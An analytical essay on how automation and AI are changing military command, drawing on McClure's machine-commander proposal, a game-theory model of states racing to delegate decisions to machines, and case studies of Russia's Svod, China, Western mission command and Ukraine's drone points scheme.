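McClure (2000), a US Air Force officer and aerospace engineer, explained the problem in *Technology and Command* using the engineering idea of a "characteristic time". A commander's characteristic time is how long he takes to observe the situation, make sense of it, decide and act, and a battlefield's is how long the situation takes to change.

McClure wanted to automate decisions so that each one took effect before the situation had changed much. He argued that when a battlefield changes faster than its commander can act, results stop being proportional to effort and war starts to look chaotic. Suppose an enemy column needs 20 minutes to cross a bridge. If a headquarters takes 10 minutes to find and strike the column, twice as many missiles will do roughly twice the damage, but if it takes 30 minutes, it will hit an empty bridge however many missiles it fires.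 McClure thought that the characteristic time of a large operation was about a day and would soon be less than an hour.

Some weapons already worked like this. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy introduced in 1979, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. The Army's Patriot air-defence system had an automatic mode, and doctrine called for using that mode against ballistic missiles. Missile defence is the best case for automation because there are only seconds to act and everyone agrees that the missile should be stopped. A brigade deciding whether to hunt radars or help the infantry usually has more time and less agreement.

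The argument also depends on how much of the delay comes from the human decision. Suppose a strike takes 30 minutes: 12 to find and identify the target, 2 for an officer to approve it and 16 for the weapon to arrive. Removing the officer would save only 7 per cent of the time. Russia's Glaz/Groza software saved far more while keeping the officer. A drone operator marks a target with one click, and the software calculates how to aim the guns. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, this cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes, mainly by replacing voice reports and manual work. But as software shortens the other steps, approval takes up a larger share of the time. If finding the target and hitting it take a minute each, the officer's two minutes are half the total.

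### A game between two rivals

Even governments that prefer to keep people in charge may feel forced to automate. The table gives invented payoffs for two rivals, A and B, with A's payoff first. Higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps human decision | B delegates to machines |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human decision | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates to machines | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose between leaving decisions to humans and delegating them to automated systems. If B leaves decisions to humans, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by holding back. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by holding back. A therefore delegates whatever it expects B to do, and so does B. Both end up with 2, although both would have had 3 if neither had delegated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command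 and Control*, describe the same pressure without the numbers. They warn that a state that restrains its autonomous systems gives its opponents a strategic advantage, and they quote Clausewitz's view that each side in a war drives the other towards extremes.

The result changes if machines make serious mistakes, such as shooting down friendly aircraft or attacking during a ceasefire. Suppose these mistakes cut the payoff for delegating alone from 4 to 2.5. A now does better to keep humans in command if B does, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5, but it still does better to delegate if B delegates. The outcome is therefore stable if both keep humans in command or if both delegate, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other.

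If A thinks there is a probability q that B will delegate, holding back gives A an average of 3 − 2q, and delegating gives it 2.5 − 0.5q. Holding back is better only if q is below one third. Anyone who wants A to automate therefore only has to convince it that there is, say, a 40 per cent chance that B will delegate. *The Autonomous Conductor*, an article from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, quotes the researcher Zena Assaad, who calls this kind of pressure a "fabricated fear of falling behind". The fear could come true, since B may automate in response to A.

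The assumption that mistakes hurt only a country that delegates alone is odd, because two automated forces could misread each other and escalate before anyone noticed. If that risk cut A's payoff from 2 to 0.5 when both countries delegate, A would do better to keep decisions with humans even if its rival delegated, because it would get 1, and there would be no reason to race.

Governments also make this choice repeatedly. In the original game, a country that delegates first gains 1 in that round but loses 1 in every later round once its rival has followed. Restraint can survive if both sides care enough about the future and can see what the other is doing. But inspecting a software setting is much harder than counting missiles, since the same drone could wait for approval one day and fire without it the next.

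Armed forces could run exercises to find out whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a game with two stable outcomes. Two sides would have the same weapons and sensors, but only one would need human approval. The enemy should be free to jam signals and plant decoys, and the umpires should count friendly and civilian deaths as well as victories. The armed forces should then repeat the exercises with both sides automated. A government's behaviour would also be evidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would delegate even if it were certain that its rival wouldn't, whereas in a game with two stable outcomes, a credible assurance from the rival would stop it.

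Such mistakes have happened in war. In 2003, during the Iraq War, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, although Iraq's air force wasn't flying. But we can't work out the size of the payoffs from those incidents, because a country might accept such losses if the same system saved a city from missiles.

Neither version of the game gives armies much reason to replace orders with rewards. Mission command already lets a crew act without waiting for instructions, while Ukraine needs a Cabinet resolution to make some changes to its points system. Software could change the points every minute, but a crew under fire would have little time to study the new values. Machines could respond immediately, as the bidders in a task auction would. Speed is therefore a much stronger reason to use automated incentives to steer machines than to steer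 people.

### Will a machine take command?

McClure expected a "machine commander" that would make and carry out decisions itself, a more radical change than faster targeting. He thought the United States was close to having the parts. Military simulations and planning tools could supply the machine's "mind", supercomputers its brain and communications networks its nervous system. The armed forces were already building all of these to help human commanders.

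McClure also argued that delegating to junior leaders wasted resources that had become scarce as American forces shrank after the Cold War. In experiments with flatter hierarchies, troops used up valuable munitions, such as guided weapons, too quickly. A single commander who directed every unit could conserve munitions, but only a machine could process enough information to do that. It also wouldn't get tired or move to another post after two years, and a copy could take over if the enemy destroyed it.

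McClure considered several objections to machine commanders. He called responsibility an intractable problem because the public might refuse to accept deaths caused by a machine's decision, even if a human would have made the same one. He noted that nobody had seriously considered the legal basis for a machine commander. Other objections were that machines lacked the creativity to handle unfamiliar events and couldn't tell from a soldier's voice whether he was afraid or just exhausted.

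His main safeguard was a human supervisor with a kill switch. He admitted that this assumed the supervisor would have time to notice a mistake and act. That assumption conflicts with his own case for the machine, because people who are too slow to make the decisions will often be too slow to stop a bad one.

McClure hoped computers would reach 1,000 trillion calculations a second by 2004. The first computer to do so arrived in 2008, and today's are far faster, but no army has openly put a machine in command of soldiers. Computing power was evidently not the main obstacle. Armies have automated separate functions, such as missile defence and target detection, and kept an officer formally in charge.

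### Command could move to the top

Simonetti and Tripodi think that technology will concentrate decisions among fewer people by moving them up to political leaders and the highest headquarters. They expect automation to speed up observing, making sense of the situation and acting, but people to keep making the decisions. They predict that leaders will direct battles in detail because they can see them in detail, and compare this to a coach who starts moving the players like chess pieces.

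When the German 7th Panzer Division crossed France in 1940, its superiors lacked the technology to control it closely. By 2003, the whole chain of command could remotely watch the US 1st Marine Division advance into Iraq, so the division had freedom only because its superiors chose to allow it. In Afghanistan, the theatre commander often had to approve targets even for squad or platoon operations.

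Simonetti and Tripodi also fear that a leader could treat AI as an "oracle" and bypass experienced staff who might object. If AI also made a war with few casualties on the leader's own side seem possible, the leader might be tempted to attack first.

Their forecast describes something that has already happened, but seeing everything takes much less time than deciding everything. Suppose a theatre has 300 platoons, and each needs one two-minute decision an hour. That is 600 minutes of work every hour, or full-time work for ten people. A general could handle a few sensitive raids this way, but in a large war someone or something else would have to make most of the decisions. An enemy who jammed the radios would also leave platoons waiting for a headquarters they couldn't reach. Centralisation is therefore most likely in small wars with high political stakes, where a single mistake matters more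 than an hour's delay.

### Shared command and smaller staffs

Anthony King's "collective command" responds to the same overload, but it spreads decisions across a team instead of moving them upwards. With AI, the team would also include data scientists and engineers. In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), King argues that AI won't replace human combatants or commanders, and that armed forces use it mainly to process information for intelligence, planning and targeting. He pays particular attention to the armed forces' growing partnership with technology companies. In *Command and Control in the Future* (2024), a study for the British Ministry of Defence, Lucas, Harrison and colleagues similarly expect the armed forces to work increasingly with partners they can neither command nor control.

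This fits how Maven's users, administrators and supplier already divide the work. But a company engineer who joins the team doesn't acquire an officer's duties. One of the generals who rejected King's theory warned that if commanders decided in boards, the enemy would "dance around" them. Software might make discussion quicker, but a person still has to settle a dispute between a lawyer who wants better imagery and an operations officer who wants to fire.

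A more optimistic forecast is that AI will give commanders back some authority by reducing their dependence on large staffs. Benjamin Jensen, a professor at the US Marine Corps University, argued in 2025 that AI agents could take over routine staff work, so that commanders could plan faster with smaller headquarters. Smaller headquarters are also harder for enemies to find.

Military planners do plenty of routine work that could be removed. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes them reconciling spreadsheets by hand and preparing briefings that are out of date before they finish. It also reports that producing strike recommendations from satellite images used to take 12 hours and takes less than a minute with Maven. The essay cites research showing that extra information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. Commanders might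 therefore understand their material better if they received less of it.

Whether a smaller staff strengthens the commander depends on who leaves. She loses little if software replaces 50 people who copied data between systems, but she becomes more dependent on the software if it also replaces the five who could tell her that it had misread a radar. An army short of recruits may not distinguish carefully between the two groups. Lucas and colleagues think automation could help offset a shortage of personnel, but they warn the ministry against believing in a technological "silver bullet".

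These forecasts partly describe different levels of command. A ship under missile attack can't wait for a committee, whereas a division planning next week's operation can. In the same war, machines could control the ship's guns, a president could approve a raid, and a small staff could share the planning of a campaign.

### Russia's slow decisions

Armies also differ in what they want software to fix. Russia's front-line officers decide too slowly. RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation* argues that this is deliberate, because the regime treats initiative at lower levels as a potential threat. The regime therefore rewards senior officers for compliance and punishes them for acting without permission. Russia also lacks a professional corps of sergeants who could lead when officers are absent or dead.

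In August 2025 Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced Svod, a system to help officers at the front. It combines satellite images, drone video and reconnaissance reports on a shared map, and is supposed to model what might happen next and suggest what to do. Russia planned to start issuing Svod in April 2026 and to have it in use across its forces by September, according to *Russia's New AI System Aims To Fix Front-Line Decision-Making*, a Forbes article by Vikram Mittal reposted by BitcoinEthereumNews. Mittal thinks commanders may be trying to make up for their officers' inexperience without changing the command structure.

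The more ambitious descriptions of Svod may be overstated. CSIS says it is unclear whether Svod is new or a revised version of earlier projects. A predecessor that had entered production by 2018 suffered from unreliable data links and weak protection against jamming. NATO C2COE's *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration* finds that Svod seems mainly to filter data and rank targets. Russian doctrine formally leaves decisions with human commanders.

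If a lieutenant hesitates because he doesn't know where the enemy is, Svod could help him a great deal. If he hesitates because his colonel punishes anyone who acts without permission, a better map won't make him bolder. Riddle's *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army* warns that AI may even deepen the gap left by poorly trained officers. One possible exception is that the lieutenant could use the software's recommendation as cover, telling the colonel that he had only followed the official system. Svod might then speed up decisions by supplying permission, even when its advice was no better than his own. (This is an inference about how officers might use it.)

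Fear also makes the data less reliable. Mittal cites Russian military bloggers who say that some officers avoid hopeless assaults by sending a few soldiers to plant flags and then filming the flags from a drone. If Svod accepted that film, its map would show a position as captured when the enemy still held it, and its next recommendation might send troops through that position.

Moscow therefore has reason to want measurements that don't depend on officers' reports. In mid-2025 Belousov ordered a database of losses inflicted by drones. A ministry video, which CSIS thinks was probably partly propaganda, showed a related system that links each drone operator's footage to a personal number and tracks whether the operator's skills are improving. The footage also helps train AI.

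Russia already pays soldiers cash for destroying tanks and aircraft. A ministry with a database like the one CSIS describes could calculate those payments directly, without involving the operator's commander. This is only a possibility, since CSIS describes the database as a tool for analysis, training and software development and doesn't report any link to pay. A government that distrusts its officers might like automated incentives because they would let it reward obedience without relying on an officer to report it honestly.

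Russia may be more willing to delegate decisions to machines than to junior officers. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds that the country is moving step by step towards letting machines make decisions at the lowest levels of combat. A drone that picks its own target after losing its radio link shows some initiative, but unlike a junior officer, it can't build a following among the troops.

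### China's doubts and the West's traditions

Since about 2015, China's military newspapers have complained of the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Most Chinese officers have never fought a war, so software trained in thousands of simulated battles could look like a substitute for experience.

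However, distrust doesn't determine how China will use the software, because leaders who doubt a commander could give him an adviser, watch him more closely or take decisions away from him. Simonetti and Tripodi report that China wants AI to turn large amounts of intelligence into a common picture and speed up decisions, which would help with any of the three. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* finds that some Chinese military thinkers now favour more flexibility and local initiative, supported by new technology.

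The Chinese Communist Party also has reasons for caution. Chinese units pair the commander with a political commissar, and party committees make major decisions collectively. A system that let the commander act within seconds would bypass the commissar. The Party might accept this for air defence but is less likely to accept it for a decision to start a battle. Simulated battles are also a poor substitute for experience if their designers have no recent war to learn from.

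Western forces start from the opposite tradition, mission command. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that this tradition positions them well to use AI to empower subordinates rather than monitor them. A platoon leader with her own analysis tools could act sensibly even after losing contact with headquarters.

But the same article quotes a French Army finding that centralising digital tools can "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative". The target approvals in Afghanistan also came from armies that officially practised mission command. Doctrine makes it embarrassing for Western generals to interfere, but doesn't stop them when a mistake could be on the news within an hour.

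The war in Ukraine offers a limited comparison. Bondar (2025) reports in *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield* that Ukraine gave small units and junior officers wide authority early in the war because it couldn't direct hundreds of missions centrally along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres. By early 2025, Russian military scholars were admitting that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine's in drone-management software. Trust in junior officers may have helped Ukraine adopt such software sooner, since a unit that can choose its own methods can also try a new program. But Ukraine also had many civilian programmers and foreign support, and the two armies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of trust.

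### What officers stand to gain and lose

Many officers have personal reasons to resist. Some generals objected to King's theory because they thought it undermined their autonomy and even their duty. King says officers often like to project a heroic image, and a Marine who had served under Mattis told him that a commander who became "just a board member" couldn't give a mission its vision. Generals who don't want to share command with their deputies might object even more strongly to sharing it with software. But some may find software easier to share command with because, unlike a deputy, it can't claim credit for a victory.

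Officers' careers give them conflicting interests. Suppose a headquarters could shrink from 500 people to 200. Its commander may welcome the change, but majors and colonels need some of the 300 lost posts for promotion. A general who can watch every platoon gains influence at the expense of the battalion commanders in between. A logistics officer might be glad to stop working on spreadsheets, but not if the army then cuts the officer's job. The people best placed to spot the software's errors may therefore also have the most to lose from it, so enthusiasts can easily dismiss their warnings as self-interest.

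Overload, however, gives commanders a reason to accept the change. McClure pointed out that human commanders need sleep, suffer under stress and make worse decisions as a result. An exhausted brigade commander with 40 targets to review may care more about getting through the list than about professional identity.

Fear of blame could be an even stronger reason to defer. Suppose an officer disagrees with the software about a target and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the software is wrong. If he follows it and it is wrong, his superiors treat the error as bad luck, and his career suffers 2 units of damage. If he overrides it and it was right, they ask why he ignored an approved system, and the damage is 10 units. The expected damage is 1.2 units if he follows the software (0.6 × 2) and 4 if he overrides it (0.4 × 10), so he follows it even though he thinks it is probably wrong. With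 these penalties, overriding the software would be better for his career only if he were more than 83 per cent sure it was wrong.

If a commander faced the same penalty for wrongly overriding the software as for wrongly accepting its advice, he would override it whenever he was more than 50 per cent sure it was wrong. An army could therefore strengthen its commanders without changing the software, by treating a reasoned override as leniently as a reasoned acceptance. It would have to apply this rule in promotion boards as well as in courts, because far more officers face a promotion board than a criminal trial. The Trump administration's campaign to restore a warrior ethos could help if it made superiors more tolerant of honest mistakes.

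These interests make open resistance less likely than a compromise. McClure described one in 2000 as the last of three choices for the United States. The country could limit how fast its forces fought, accept machine command for some missions, or insist that "the human will always be in command" while computers planned and carried out operations for a whole theatre. He expected this last choice to cause many practical problems. However, it gives almost everyone something they want, since generals keep their title, tired staffs get help, companies sell software and politicians can tell voters that a person decides. Project Ploughshares compares the result to a conductor who stays on the podium while the tempo and cues come from elsewhere.

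### Losing authority to a ministry

An officer who loses authority to a points scheme may lose it to other people rather than to software. If Ukraine's government recorded points in a paper ledger, crews would still have a reason to chase the targets it valued most. One test of who has gained the authority is what would happen if everyone agreed to switch the software off. If the ministry would still set the priorities, the ministry has gained it. If nobody could say what the priorities were without the program, the authority has passed to the program and whoever designed it.

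Ministries have good reasons to want such a scheme. A minister who wants more attacks on radars would normally have to persuade the general staff, which would then have to persuade brigade commanders. A reward reaches the crews directly and carries less legal risk for the minister than an order would. McNamara used cost analysis to take budget decisions from the service chiefs, and a modern minister could use a points table to take a share of combat decisions.

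Officers therefore have more reason to resist the ministry than the software. Software may relieve them of work and some blame, whereas a reward set by someone else leaves them responsible for crews whose priorities they no longer fully control. The ministry is also easier to resist because officers know whom to argue with. Ukraine's commanders objected to the low reward for infantry and got it raised, which would have been harder if a formula had set it and nobody could explain why. But officers won't all agree. The commander of a highly ranked unit may support the scheme because it brings him more drones, while his superior opposes it because it sends those drones to the wrong sector.

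Officers may also help the ministry introduce its scheme by adopting software they want for other reasons. In Ukraine, officers who welcomed Delta for its battlefield map also helped build the video records that let the government reward their crews directly.
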